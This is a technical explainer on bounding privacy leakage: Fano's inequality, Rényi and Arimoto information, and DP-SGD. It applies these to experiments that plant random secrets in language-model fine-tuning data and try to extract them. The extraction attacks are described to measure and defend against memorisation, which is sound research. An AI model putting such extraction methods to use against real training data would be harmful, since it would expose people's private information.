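The epsilon at this noise level was about 2, which looks much worse. If the mechanism satisfied pure ε-DP with ε = 2, the odds bound would allow a success rate of 81%. But Gaussian noise never satisfies pure ε-DP, so this epsilon must come with a δ, which Guo and colleagues do not state. They argue that epsilon overstates the leak and that σ = 0.1 is a reasonable choice for this dataset.

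The two numbers differ partly because one concerns an average and the other a worst case. The Fano bound also uses only the distances between three models that differ in one gene entry of one real record, while differential privacy has to hold for any change to any record in any dataset, including a patient with extreme values for every feature. The smaller number therefore applies only to this gene in these data. If a hospital sets σ by measuring the distances, the noise level also depends on confidential records, and the bound does not account for what that choice of σ might reveal.

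### What a patient or a hospital can conclude

The 43% limit on the accuracy of guessing a patient's gene type uses the gene frequencies in the whole dataset as the prior, so an adversary who knows more about her could exceed it. The strong adversary also knows her race and warfarin dose, which both help to predict the gene. Fredrikson and colleagues trained a regression to predict VKORC1 from such information, and it was about 5 points more accurate than their attack, so its accuracy was probably above 60%. An attacker who can do this well without her record has a much higher baseline than 36.7%. Guo and colleagues define the game with probabilities conditional on the patient's known attributes, but their experiment does not condition on them.

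Adding noise to the weights does little to prevent this kind of inference as long as the model still predicts doses well. Hannun and colleagues also tested an attack modelled on Fredrikson and colleagues' and found that its accuracy tended to rise and fall with the accuracy of the dosing model.

The risk also varies between patients. Hannun and colleagues measured how strongly each patient's gene entry affects the weights and sorted the patients into ten groups. At a low noise level, the attack was much more accurate in the most exposed group than in the least exposed one. When they retrained the model repeatedly with less weight on the most exposed patients, the differences shrank substantially after two rounds and nearly disappeared after ten. A hospital that doesn't retrain its model this way should calculate the bound for its most exposed patients, since an average over all patients could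 hide their higher risk.

The hospital also needs to know how the noise affects treatment, which a moderate rise in squared error doesn't show. Fredrikson and colleagues simulated 90-day clinical trials in which differentially private models set the starting dose. At epsilons of 5 or less, the risk of death and other bad outcomes rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the standard fixed starting dose. Their mechanism adds noise to the function that training minimises, so their figures don't carry over to output perturbation. But a fixed dose is still the right comparison, because it reveals nothing about anyone's genes.

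### When one value is much more likely

A patient-specific prior creates a problem for the Fano bound itself. Suppose the patient's race, dose and other attributes make the probabilities of the three gene types 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so the entropy of the secret is now 0.358 nats. Suppose also that the hospital publishes nothing, so the mutual information and the true advantage are both 0.

Fano's inequality requires the error rate t to satisfy

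0.358 ≤ h(t) + t·ln 2

The smallest t that satisfies Fano's inequality is 0.0876. This bounds the adversary's success rate at 91.2%, against a baseline of 90%, and the advantage at 0.124. Guo and colleagues' Algorithm 1 would therefore output a possible advantage of 0.12 even when nothing is released.

As with the uneven prior in the survey, the cause is the term t·ln(M − 1), which treats the wrong values as equally likely. With an error rate of 8.76%, each of the two wrong values would need a probability of 4.38%, but the rarest type has a prior probability of only 1%. Some mechanism can attain the classical bound exactly if t/(M − 1) is no larger than the prior probability of the rarest value. With the dataset's frequencies, this holds whenever the bound on success is at least 41.2%. Fano's step therefore adds no looseness to the experiment's 43% bound, and any looseness comes from the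 cap on mutual information. The flaw also disappears for a yes-or-no secret, because ln(M − 1) is then zero.

Scarlett and Cevher warn that the classical form can be too weak to be useful when the prior is far from uniform, and they point to another proof that avoids the problem. Write s for the adversary's success, p* for the baseline, and

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities a and b.

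1. The mutual information is the divergence between the true joint distribution of secret and release and the distribution they would have if they were independent.
2. The data-processing inequality says that no calculation on the data can increase a divergence. One such calculation is to make the adversary's guess and record only whether it is right. Hence kl(s‖q) ≤ I(X;Y), where q is the success rate of the same guessing strategy when the release is independent of the secret.
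3. An independent release is useless to the adversary, so q ≤ p*.
4. If s is above p*, raising q to p* brings the two probabilities closer together and can only reduce the divergence. Therefore

kl(s‖p*) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the *baseline form* of Fano's inequality. If the mutual information is zero, the inequality limits s to p*, so the advantage is 0, as it should be. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove a more general version for any prior and trace the reduction to yes-or-no events back to earlier work.

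If all M values are equally likely, p* = 1/M, and writing out the divergence with s = 1 − t gives

kl(1 − t‖1/M) = ln M − h(t) − t·ln(M − 1)

Requiring this to be at most I(X;Y) is the classical inequality, so the two forms agree for uniform priors. Either form would give the same survey results.

For other priors, the baseline form is not always the better one. This table compares the bounds on the advantage for the prior (0.90, 0.09, 0.01):

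| Mutual information (nats) | Classical form | Baseline form | Largest advantage possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The last column is calculated using the mechanism that helps the adversary most with a given amount of information. In these rows, that mechanism ignores the rarest type and uses all its information to separate the other two. The baseline form is correct at zero nats, but it rises so steeply that the classical form gives a smaller bound from just below 0.001 nats. With the frequencies in the warfarin data, the classical form is better above about 0.0003 nats. At the experiment's 0.016 nats, it limits the advantage to 0.10, while the baseline form limits it to 0.14. For a yes-or-no secret, the classical form is never worse. Both inequalities always hold, so an analyst can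 compute both and use the smaller result.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a closed formula that needs no search:

s ≤ p* + √(I(X;Y) / max(ln(1/p*), 2))

It shows that the baseline form rises quickly because the square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself. At 0.016 nats and a baseline of 36.7%, it gives 45.7%, almost the same as the 45.5% from solving the baseline form numerically. The formula is more helpful for secrets that are hard to guess, because ln(1/p*) is then larger, for example 9.2 for a random four-digit PIN.

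The same proof works if near misses count as correct, because the second step only requires a rule for deciding whether a guess is right. *An information diffusion Fano inequality* (2015) states a version for any such rule. If a patient's age is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99 and a guess within two years counts as correct, the baseline becomes 5% and nothing else in the inequality changes. An analyst then doesn't need age bands, which would treat 49 and 50 as entirely different if a boundary fell between them.

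## A random secret in a language model's training text

Some secrets have billions of possible values, far more than the three of a gene type. Suppose a company takes an existing language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on customer messages, one of which reads "John Smith's credit card number is X". The release is the fine-tuned model, and the secret X is equally likely to be any of M values. The baseline, 1/M, is so close to zero that the advantage and the success rate are practically the same. An adversary needs a lot of information to pick out one value among billions, so the model could leak several nats about X without revealing it.

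In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a small language model on financial news plus one sentence containing a social security number. Given the sentence's opening words and the first few digits, the model completed the number. They then planted random nine-digit numbers and measured their *exposure*, which is roughly how many times an adversary could halve the list of possible numbers by ranking them with the model. Thirty halvings are enough to single out one number. In a model trained without differential privacy, the estimated exposure was 31 and the number could be extracted. In models trained with differential privacy, with epsilon ranging from 0.65 to a billion, exposure never exceeded 3.2 and extraction failed, even at the upper end of that range, where the theory guarantees nothing.

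In *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018), Apple researchers Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues make a theoretical argument about a "curious onlooker", such as an employee who sees the updates that users' phones send in but knows little about the users. Under ε-DP, a release can multiply the onlooker's chance of a correct reconstruction by at most e^ε. If that chance starts at one in ten billion, an ε of 10 still leaves it below one in 450,000. Bhowmick and colleagues don't extend the argument to powerful outsiders, who may already know a great deal about a person, and consider a small ε essentially the only effective protection against them.

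### Why the tolerable leak grows with log M

Fano's inequality leads to a similar conclusion for average leaks. For a uniform secret, its simple form, which replaces h(t) with ln 2 and M − 1 with M, is

success ≤ (I(X;Y) + ln 2)/ln M

If the mutual information is a fraction c of ln M, the bound is c + ln 2/ln M. The second term shrinks as M grows, so for large M the bound depends almost entirely on c. Guo and colleagues conclude that the tolerable epsilon should grow in proportion to ln M. Each extra random digit in the secret adds 2.3 nats to ln M.

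As the leak goes to zero, the bound on the adversary's success rate approaches the leftover term, 1/log M, while the success rate itself falls to 1/M. For M = 10^10, these limits are 3% and one in ten billion. The full inequality doesn't leave this gap. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) derives the same formula but mistakenly concludes that the success rate itself approaches 1/log M.

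### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on one sentence

Guo and colleagues tested their bound on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the version of GPT-2 they used had a vocabulary of 50,256 tokens. They drew one token at random, replaced X with it in the credit card sentence, and fine-tuned the model on that sentence alone.

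The mechanism was *DP-SGD*, the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy. Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient for each example, which indicates how to change the model's weights to predict that example better, and moves the weights in the average direction. DP-SGD makes two changes:

- It *clips* each example's gradient, which means shortening it to length C if it is longer. No single example can then move the model further than that in one step.
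- It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum of the clipped gradients, so that the noise can hide one example's contribution.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) combined these changes with an "accountant", a procedure that adds up the privacy loss from all the steps. Each training step normally uses a random batch of examples, which reduces the privacy loss because a given example is often absent. Here the sentence with the secret was the whole dataset, so every step used it.

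Guo and colleagues set C = 1 and fine-tuned either the whole model or only its last layer for one, two or five steps, with various noise levels. The adversary guessed the token whose log-likelihood increased most during fine-tuning. Using the plain likelihood instead worked much worse. The researchers measured the advantage over 1,000 runs, each with a new secret.

Guo and colleagues label their horizontal axis epsilon, but it shows the Rényi DP parameter of order 1, written γ here. At γ = 6, the bound on the advantage was close to 0.5, and the attacks achieved a far smaller advantage. They call this non-trivial protection for a relatively large epsilon. Epsilon is even larger under the usual (ε, δ)-DP definition, where γ = 6 corresponds to an epsilon of about 20 at δ = 10^−5.

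The weakness of the attacks doesn't prove that the bound is loose. Guo and colleagues built their secrets from tokens that GPT-2 already knew, which may have made the attacks weaker. In a later GPT-2 experiment, Swanberg and colleagues used tokens that were new to the model, because earlier work had found this essential for attacks on privately fine-tuned models.

### Two formulas that differ by a factor of four

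The paper gives two formulas for γ. The description of the experiment gives αT/(2σ²) for order α and T steps, which is T/(2σ²) at order 1. The plot uses 2T/σ², which is four times as large.

The difference comes from the definition of neighbouring datasets. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) explains it with a single-number gradient between −1 and 1. Setting one record's gradient to zero changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing the record can turn a gradient of 1 into −1, a change of 2. For clipped gradients in any number of dimensions, *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) gives the limits as C for adding or removing a record and 2C for replacing one. The divergence between two Gaussians grows with the square of the distance between their centres, so doubling the distance quadruples γ.

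Guo and colleagues' theorem compares models trained on two different secrets, which is a replacement, so the formula 2T/σ² applies. For γ = 6, σ is 0.58 with one training step and 1.29 with five.

The distinction matters in practice because most privacy software reports the add-or-remove epsilon. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of datasets that differed in one record, choosing the two versions of that record to pull the model in opposite directions. An adversary could tell which dataset had been used more reliably than the add-or-remove epsilon allows, and the measured leakage closely matched the epsilon for replacement.

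Even with the right formula, Algorithm 1 gives a bound of 0.62, not 0.5, for a cap of 6 nats and M = 50,256. The difference comes from orders above 1.

### Arimoto information and the generalised Fano inequality

An adversary needs a very large probability ratio to pick out one token among 50,256, and Rényi divergences of higher order weight such ratios more heavily. Using those orders requires a matching measure of information.

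The *Rényi entropy* of order α is

H_α(X) = 1/(1 − α) · ln Σ p_x^α

Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, explain why the uncertainty that remains after a release needs a more complicated definition. The obvious choice is to average the Rényi entropy of the adversary's beliefs over all outputs, but this average can be higher than H_α(X), as if the release had made the secret more uncertain. Arimoto's definition avoids this:

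H_α(X|Y) = α/(1 − α) · ln E_Y[(Σ P(x|Y)^α)^(1/α)]

The *Arimoto information* of order α is the reduction in the entropy of X from observing Y, I_α(X;Y) = H_α(X) − H_α(X|Y). At order 1 it is the ordinary mutual information. As α goes to infinity, H_α(X|Y) approaches −ln(p), where p is the success rate of the best possible guess, so the Arimoto information of infinite order determines p exactly.

Sason and Verdú prove a Fano inequality for every positive order:

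H_α(X|Y) ≤ ln M − d_α(t‖1 − 1/M)

where d_α is the Rényi divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities t and 1 − 1/M. The usual proof fails here, because it splits the uncertainty about a pair into two parts, and Arimoto's entropy can't be split that way. For a uniform secret there is a shorter proof. Take the argument for the baseline form, which records only whether the guess is right, and replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Rényi divergence. With s for the success rate, the result is

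d_α(s‖1/M) ≤ I_α(X;Y)

Guo and colleagues prove that if a mechanism satisfies Rényi DP of order α with parameter γ_α, the Arimoto information is at most γ_α. Their Algorithm 2 runs the same search as Algorithm 1, but uses H_α(X), this limit and the generalised inequality. Every order gives a valid bound, so an analyst can try many and keep the lowest.

For Gaussian noise the cap is proportional to the order. In the GPT-2 experiment at γ = 6, it is 6α:

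| Order α | Cap on Arimoto information (nats) | Bound on success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.62 |
| 1.1 | 6.6 | 0.55 |
| 1.3 | 7.8 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 9.0 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 1 |

Raising the order increases the information required for a given success rate, but it also raises the cap. At first the requirement grows faster than the cap, so the bound improves. By order 2 the cap exceeds the secret's entropy of 10.8 nats, so the bound is useless. The best value, 0.48 near order 1.3, agrees with the plotted bound of about 0.5, so higher orders explain the discrepancy.

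A slightly weaker version needs no search. For a uniform secret, leaving out the part of d_α that concerns wrong guesses gives the bound of Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, which comes from their theory of reconstruction robustness. With caps of γα, the best order is √(ln M/γ), and the bound becomes

success ≤ exp(−(√ln M − √γ)²)

whenever γ is below ln M. For GPT-2 this gives 0.49.

### A better comparison for the same training run

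Guo and colleagues' general theorem is very loose here, and they suspect it causes most of the remaining gap between the bound and the attacks. Rényi accounting can give a much tighter bound by comparing different training runs, although they suspect the gap is an inherent limit of Rényi accounting.

The mutual information is the average divergence between the release for each secret and the average release P̄. Replacing P̄ with any other distribution that doesn't depend on the secret can only increase this average, so the result is still an upper bound on the mutual information. One such distribution is the output of the same training run without the credit card sentence. In this experiment, that run consists only of noise. Including the sentence moves each step by at most C, whichever token it contains, so the mutual information is at most T/(2σ²).

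This is the smaller of the paper's two formulas. It is the wrong parameter for the theorem, which compares two secrets, but the new argument shows that it is a valid upper bound on the mutual information. In Cuff and Yu's picture of a ball, the theorem uses the diameter, 2C, and the new argument uses the radius, C. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) also uses add-or-remove neighbours in its bounds on extracting a secret.

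The new cap is 1.5 nats, compared with 6 nats from the theorem, and Algorithm 1 lowers the bound on success from 0.62 to 0.18. The same comparison works at higher orders, where the cap is 1.5α. Near order 2.7, the bound falls to 0.014, compared with 0.48 from the theorem. This assumes that training follows the DP-SGD recipe exactly, with one clipped gradient and fresh noise in every step.

Pradhan and colleagues' warning still holds for epsilon itself. An adversary who has narrowed the secret to two candidate tokens compares two models that were both trained on the sentence, and the odds between those tokens can shift by more than the add-or-remove epsilon suggests.

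### Ten billion possible secrets

Guo and colleagues illustrate the log M rule with social security numbers. They set M = 10^10, but these numbers have nine digits, so the true M is at most 10^9. They write that an adversary has the same advantage in reconstructing this secret at an epsilon of ln(10^10), about 23, as in membership inference at an epsilon of 1. *Membership inference* means guessing whether a given record was in the training data, so the secret has two possible values.

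Comparing the two bounds is uninformative because neither rules out anything. A secret with two equally likely values has an entropy of 0.69 nats, less than the cap of 1, so the paper's Algorithm 1 returns an advantage of 1. For M = 10^10, the cap equals the entropy, so the algorithm again returns 1.

A fairer test sets the cap to half of ln M in each case. The bound on success is then 89% for two values, 56% for GPT-2's 50,256 tokens and 53% for ten billion values. So the rule that the same fraction of ln M gives the same risk roughly holds for large M, but not for a yes-or-no secret.

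For M = 10^10, half of ln M is about 11.5. What an epsilon of 11.5 promises depends heavily on which definition it belongs to:

| Guarantee, for M = 10^10 | Bound on success at 11.5 | Largest parameter that keeps success below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information at most γ | 53% | 0.17 |
| Rényi DP with parameter γα at every order α | 14% | 7.0 |
| Pure ε-DP | 0.001% | 18.4 |

The 53% in the first row requires only a cap on mutual information, which Rényi DP of order 1 provides. This cap limits only the average leakage, so a mechanism can satisfy it and still reveal the whole secret in about half of its releases and nothing in the rest. Gaussian noise doesn't behave this way, and the bound in the second row uses this fact by combining all orders of Rényi DP. The odds bound in the last row, about one in 100,000, requires pure ε-DP, which the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD never satisfies.

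An analyst with a pure guarantee of ε = 11.5 could also use the survey's crude cap, I(X;Y) ≤ ε, and get a bound of 53%. This bound is valid, but it is more than 50,000 times higher than the odds bound.

The last column shows how the log M rule works at a risk level that somebody might actually accept. All three parameters grow with log M, but at very different rates. If the secret gains one random digit, the tolerable mutual information rises by only 0.02 nats, the Gaussian parameter by 1.3 and the pure epsilon by 2.3. Che and colleagues give a simple rule for the pure case. Success stays below a level τ of at most one half if

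ln M ≥ ε + ln(1/τ)

They prove that this is exact for uniform secrets. For other secrets, −ln of the baseline replaces ln M. The rule supports Guo and colleagues' claim more strongly than Fano's inequality does, because it lets epsilon rise by a full nat for every nat added to ln M.

In all of these bounds, M must count only the values that the adversary can't already rule out. A typical card number has 16 digits, but the first six identify the bank and shop receipts often print the last four. One of the digits is a checksum, so an adversary who knows those ten digits has only 100,000 candidates for the other six. At a pure epsilon of 11.5, the odds bound on the adversary's chance of guessing the number is about 50%, up from one in 100,000 for a blind guess.

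### From one copy to fifty

Developers who train with DP-SGD usually report an epsilon and a δ, and a uniform secret has a simple bound in those terms. Compare the model with one trained without the sentence. For each value x, the chance that the adversary names x when x is the secret is at most e^ε times the chance of naming x without the sentence, plus δ. The chances of naming the different values without the sentence add up to at most 1. Averaging over the M values gives

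success ≤ e^ε/M + δ

At ε = 11.5 and δ = 10^−5, this allows a success rate of two in 100,000 for M = 10^10, nearly as good as the pure guarantee. But this epsilon isn't interchangeable with the Rényi parameter in the table. Gaussian noise with γ = 11.5 has an epsilon of about 31 at the same δ, and e^31 is far larger than M, so the bound is vacuous.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10^−5 on four models with one to two billion parameters. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data, each between one and 50 times. The attacker gave the model the text that came before a secret and recovered the secret if it appeared anywhere in the output. Without protection, the attacker recovered at least half of the secrets that appeared ten times in the data from both LLaMA-3.2-1B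 and Gemma-2-2B. Clipping without noise raised the number of repetitions needed, but the attacker still recovered at least half of the secrets that appeared 50 times from both models. With DP-SGD, the attacker recovered no secrets from any of the four models.

For a random ten-digit number that appears once, the formula limits success to about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from δ. Real addresses and phone numbers are easier to guess than random ones. The epsilon covers only one copy of the secret, and repetition weakens the guarantee much faster than it helped the attacks. Under the general conversion that Pradhan and colleagues quote, k copies multiply epsilon by k and δ by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). At ε = 5, two copies raise δ to 0.0015 and three raise it to 0.22. With four copies, δ exceeds 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Noor and colleagues' result for secrets repeated 50 times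 therefore depends on the attacks they tried, as did Carlini and colleagues' result at an epsilon of a billion.

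## A mechanism that publishes the secret one time in a hundred

A mechanism can meet a cap on mutual information and still reveal the entire secret in some of its releases. In the standard example, a customer has a random ten-digit account number, so M = 10^10. With probability c = 0.01, the mechanism prints the full number. Otherwise it prints a blank page.

A blank page is equally likely whatever the number is, so it leaves the adversary's uncertainty at ln M, or 23.03 nats. A printed number reduces the uncertainty to zero. The mutual information is the average reduction, c·ln M = 0.230 nats. An adversary who copies the number if it appears and guesses blindly otherwise succeeds with probability 0.01 + 0.99/10^10, or about 1%.

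With M this large, Fano's inequality requires the success rate s to satisfy

s·ln M − h(s) ≤ 0.230

The largest such s is 1.30%, so the bound is only 0.3 percentage points above the true value. The simple form of the inequality gives 4.0%. Mutual information alone can't give a tighter bound, because randomised response with the same 0.230 nats meets this one exactly when it prints the true number 1.30% of the time and a random wrong number otherwise.

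### The same nats under pure differential privacy

The conversion from Cuff and Yu used for the survey caps the mutual information of any mechanism that satisfies pure ε-DP with ε = ln 2 (about 0.69) at 0.231 nats. With this cap, Fano's inequality again gives 1.3%. But the odds bound limits success to 2 in 10^10, about fifty million times lower than the success rate of the mechanism that prints the number.

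Part of this difference comes from the loose conversion. The staircase mechanisms, which leak the most at a given epsilon, reach only 0.060 nats at ε = ln 2. A fairer comparison is with a mechanism that publishes a random list of half the ten billion possible numbers and includes the true one 82.6% of the time. Its actual mutual information is 0.230 nats and its epsilon is 1.55. An adversary who picks a number from the list is right 1.7 times in 10^10.

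Both mechanisms leak the same amount of information on average, but the printing mechanism leaks all of it in 1% of its releases, while the list mechanism leaks it evenly across all of them. If a company had 10,000 customers, the printing mechanism would expose about 100 account numbers, and the list mechanism would almost certainly expose none.

The success rate also does not measure whether the adversary can tell which guesses are correct. Randomised response at 1.30% gives the adversary a slightly higher success rate than the printing mechanism, but each number it outputs is wrong with probability 98.7%. A thief would have to try the numbers of about 77 customers to find one that works, whereas with the printing mechanism the thief knows immediately which customers' numbers work.

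Mutual information also averages over the values of the secret. Suppose a mechanism prints a warning if the account number is 0000000000 and a blank page for every other number. With a uniform prior, its mutual information is about 2.4 billionths of a nat, yet it always exposes a customer whose number is 0000000000.

Defenders of the average can reply that Fano's bound describes the risk correctly. Before the release, each customer of the first company faces a 1% chance of exposure, and the bound allows 1.3%. The mistake is to interpret 0.23 nats as a small leak about everyone. They can also point to Gaussian noise with a Rényi parameter of 0.23 at order 1, for which the formula from the credit card example limits success to about 8 in a billion. But that formula requires the parameters at higher orders, which a cap on mutual information alone doesn't provide. The objection to the average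 therefore also applies to PAC privacy, which adds noise until the mutual information falls below a chosen cap.

### The probability c as a delta

In approximate differential privacy, c appears as δ. Replacing one account number with another changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 0.01, so the printing mechanism satisfies (0, 0.01)-DP. A larger ε doesn't permit a smaller δ, because each printed number has probability 0.01 under one secret and zero under all the others. The bound e^ε/M + δ then gives a success rate of 1%, which is almost exactly the true rate. With a δ of 10^−5, the mechanism could print the number at most once in 100,000 releases.

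For this mechanism, the popular reading of δ as a probability of failure is correct. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) gives a formula that explains when this reading holds. If an output is r times as likely under one secret as under another, and r exceeds e^ε, the output adds its probability times 1 − e^ε/r to δ. An output with r just above e^ε therefore adds almost nothing. Every printed number has an infinite r, so it adds its full probability.

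In general, δ is therefore only a lower limit on the probability that the ratio exceeds e^ε. However, (ε, δ)-DP does limit the probability of a ratio above e^(2ε) to at most δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), which is 1.58δ at ε = 1. Saeidian and colleagues note that a slightly larger δ is usually harmless, but doubling ε weakens the guarantee exponentially.

### Cuff and Yu's worst case over records and priors

Cuff and Yu keep mutual information as the measure but take its worst case over people and priors. Write X₁, …, X_n for the records, Y for the release and X₋ᵢ for all the records except the i-th. A mechanism satisfies μ-mutual-information differential privacy, or μ-MI-DP, if

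I(Xᵢ; Y | X₋ᵢ) ≤ μ

for every person i and every joint prior on the whole dataset. The condition on X₋ᵢ represents the strong adversary. Cuff and Yu think this makes the assumption easier to see than the usual definition does, where it is implicit in the idea of neighbouring datasets.

Their main theorem places the new definition between the two standard ones:

ε-DP is stronger than MI-DP, which is at least as strong as (ε, δ)-DP.

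Here, one definition is "stronger" than another if a small enough parameter under the first guarantees parameters as small as one likes under the second. MI-DP and (ε, δ)-DP are equivalent in this sense if the records or the outputs have a limited number of possible values. The proof has three parts.

1. *From ε-DP to MI-DP.* The convexity argument from the survey works for any prior and any fixed values of the other records, so the cap on the Kullback–Leibler divergence also caps the worst-case mutual information. For small ε, this cap is about ε²/2.
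2. *From MI-DP to (ε, δ)-DP.* Take two neighbouring datasets and any set A of outputs. Since MI-DP covers every prior, it covers the one that gives each dataset a probability of one half. Record only whether the output falls in A, which can't increase the mutual information. The problem now has a yes-or-no secret and a yes-or-no release. If the two probabilities of A differ by d, an adversary can guess the dataset with an error rate of (1 − d)/2, and Fano's inequality requires ln 2 − μ ≤ h((1 − d)/2). This limits d to at most √(2μ), so the mechanism satisfies (0, √(2μ))-DP.
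3. *From (ε, δ)-DP back to MI-DP.* Any (ε, δ) guarantee can be rewritten with ε = 0 and a larger δ. If each record has at most N possible values, the mutual information is then at most 2h(δ) + 2δ·ln(N + 1).

Cuff and Yu test the last bound using the printing mechanism, which information theorists call an erasure channel. For δ = 0.01 and ten billion values, the bound is 0.57 nats and the true mutual information is 0.23 nats. The equivalence holds only when the number of values is limited, because with δ fixed at 0.01, longer account numbers raise the mutual information without limit.

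Converting between the definitions weakens the guarantee. A cap of 0.23 nats guarantees only a δ of 0.65, even if we solve the inequality in part 2 exactly. To guarantee δ = 10^−5 from mutual information alone, an organisation would have to keep μ below about 5 × 10^−11 nats.

Maximising over priors and people catches some mechanisms that a single average misses. The mechanism that reacts only to the number 0000000000 leaks almost nothing under a uniform prior, but a prior that gives this number a probability of one half raises the leak to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Maximising over people catches a mechanism that always prints the seventh customer's number and ignores everyone else's. But the definition still averages over outputs, and the uniform prior is already the worst one for the mechanism that publishes the secret one time in a hundred, so that mechanism satisfies MI-DP at the same 0.23 nats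 as before.

The caps of successive releases add up, as epsilons do. A hundred independent runs of the printing mechanism on one customer have a combined cap of 23.03 nats, which is the entire entropy of the customer's number. The true chance that at least one run prints the number is 63%.

Cuff and Yu acknowledge two other limits. One is that the definition protects against the strong adversary, but an adversary who knows less can sometimes learn more. Suppose 1,000 records all contain the same yes-or-no answer, and the mechanism publishes their mean with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. The mean is either 0 or 1 and the noise is typically about 0.01, so the release reveals everyone's answer. The strong adversary learns nothing from it because they have already seen the answer in the other 999 records. This can't happen if the records are independent, and the bound on what the strong adversary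 learns then also applies to an adversary who knows none of the other records.

MI-DP's other limitation is that it does not guarantee protection for groups. Suppose a couple's two records contain their account numbers. If the numbers match, the mechanism prints the shared number 1% of the time. If they differ, it prints "different" 1% of the time. Otherwise, it prints nothing. An adversary who knows the husband's number can learn only whether the wife's is the same, so the mechanism satisfies MI-DP with a cap of 0.007 nats. But someone who knows only that the couple share an account gains 0.23 nats about its number, and this gain would grow without bound as account numbers got longer. Pure ε-DP prevents this, because changing two records changes any probability by at most a factor of e^(2ε). Cuff and Yu suggest that the lack of a group guarantee may be an advantage, since strictly limiting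 what a release reveals about whole groups also limits how useful it can be.

Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022), in *Pufferfish Privacy*, extend the definition to a framework in which the analyst specifies what is secret and what is known about the data. They limit the mutual information between the release and the secret, given the public information. This also lets the analyst account for correlated records.

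### Measuring the guess directly

Mutual information was designed for sending and compressing messages. A channel that delivers a message one time in a hundred can be quite valuable to a thief even though it is nearly useless to the sender. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) makes a similar argument with an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith.

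Two programs each handle a random 64-bit key. Program A publishes the whole key if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes the number 1. Program B always publishes the key's first nine bits. Program A's output has less mutual information with the key, 5.66 nats compared with 6.24 for program B. But an adversary can guess the key correctly at least one time in eight from program A, and only about 3 times in 10^17 from program B, so choosing the program with less mutual information would be a serious mistake.

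Smith proposed measuring the adversary's chance of guessing the secret in one try. The *min-entropy* of a secret is −ln of its largest probability, so it depends only on the baseline. The *min-entropy leakage* is the reduction in min-entropy after the release, which works out to

ln(success / baseline)

where success is that of the best possible guess. It is also the Arimoto information of infinite order. For the printing mechanism, success is 10^8 times the baseline, so the leakage is 18.4 nats. For the list of half the numbers, it is 0.50 nats.

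Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, prove that ε-DP limits the min-entropy leakage about one person to ε nats against a strong adversary, whatever the prior. Their main result concerns the whole dataset. For u people whose records each have v possible values, the leakage is at most

u·ln(v·e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε))

and some mechanism reaches this limit under a uniform prior. Take 100 yes-or-no answers and ε = ln 2. The limit is 28.8 nats out of a possible 69.3, and randomised response reaches it if each person's answer is true two thirds of the time. The adversary's chance of guessing all 100 answers rises from 8 in 10^31 to 2.5 in 10^18, an enormous factor that still leaves the guess hopeless.

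Alvim and colleagues credit Barthe and Köpf with the first study of this limit for whole datasets. Barthe and Köpf considered only whether each person is in the data, which is the case v = 2. They proved an upper bound that wasn't tight in general, and showed that any limit must depend on the number of people. The best limit they thought possible turned out to be the formula above.

But low min-entropy leakage doesn't imply differential privacy, because this measure also averages over outputs. The printing mechanism has high min-entropy leakage mainly because account numbers are hard to guess. If the secret is an HIV test result with even odds, printing it 1% of the time raises the adversary's chance of guessing it from 50% to 50.5%. The min-entropy leakage is then only 0.01 nats, though one patient in a hundred has their result published.

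Min-entropy leakage can also be zero when the adversary has learned something. In the earlier example of a condition that affects 5% of patients, the published diagnosis was correct three times in four and never changed the best guess. Suppose the clinic has twenty wards with the same number of patients in each, and one ward holds all the patients with the condition. If the adversary wants to guess which ward a patient is in, the same diagnosis raises the chance of being right from 5% to 7.5%.

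*Maximal leakage*, which Issa and colleagues introduce, allows for such goals. It is the largest value of ln(success / baseline) for anything that depends on the secret, including things that depend on it only partly or at random. This would seem to require checking infinitely many possible goals, but Issa and colleagues prove a short formula:

maximal leakage = ln Σ_y max_x Pr(y | x)

The measure adds up, over all outputs y, the highest probability of y under any possible secret, and takes the logarithm of the sum. For the noisy diagnosis, this is ln(0.75 + 0.75) = 0.41 nats, which corresponds to the factor of 1.5 in the ward example. As in that example, the proof splits each common value of the secret into pieces as rare as the rarest value, so an adversary who wants the exact piece has no easy guess to start from.

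For the printing mechanism, the formula gives ln(1 − c + cM), or 18.4 nats. Maximal leakage depends on which secrets are possible but not on how likely they are, so the analyst doesn't need to know the adversary's prior. It is never smaller than the mutual information and can exceed it by any factor. Issa and colleagues also prove that maximal leakage stays the same if the adversary may guess several times or choose what to guess after seeing the release.

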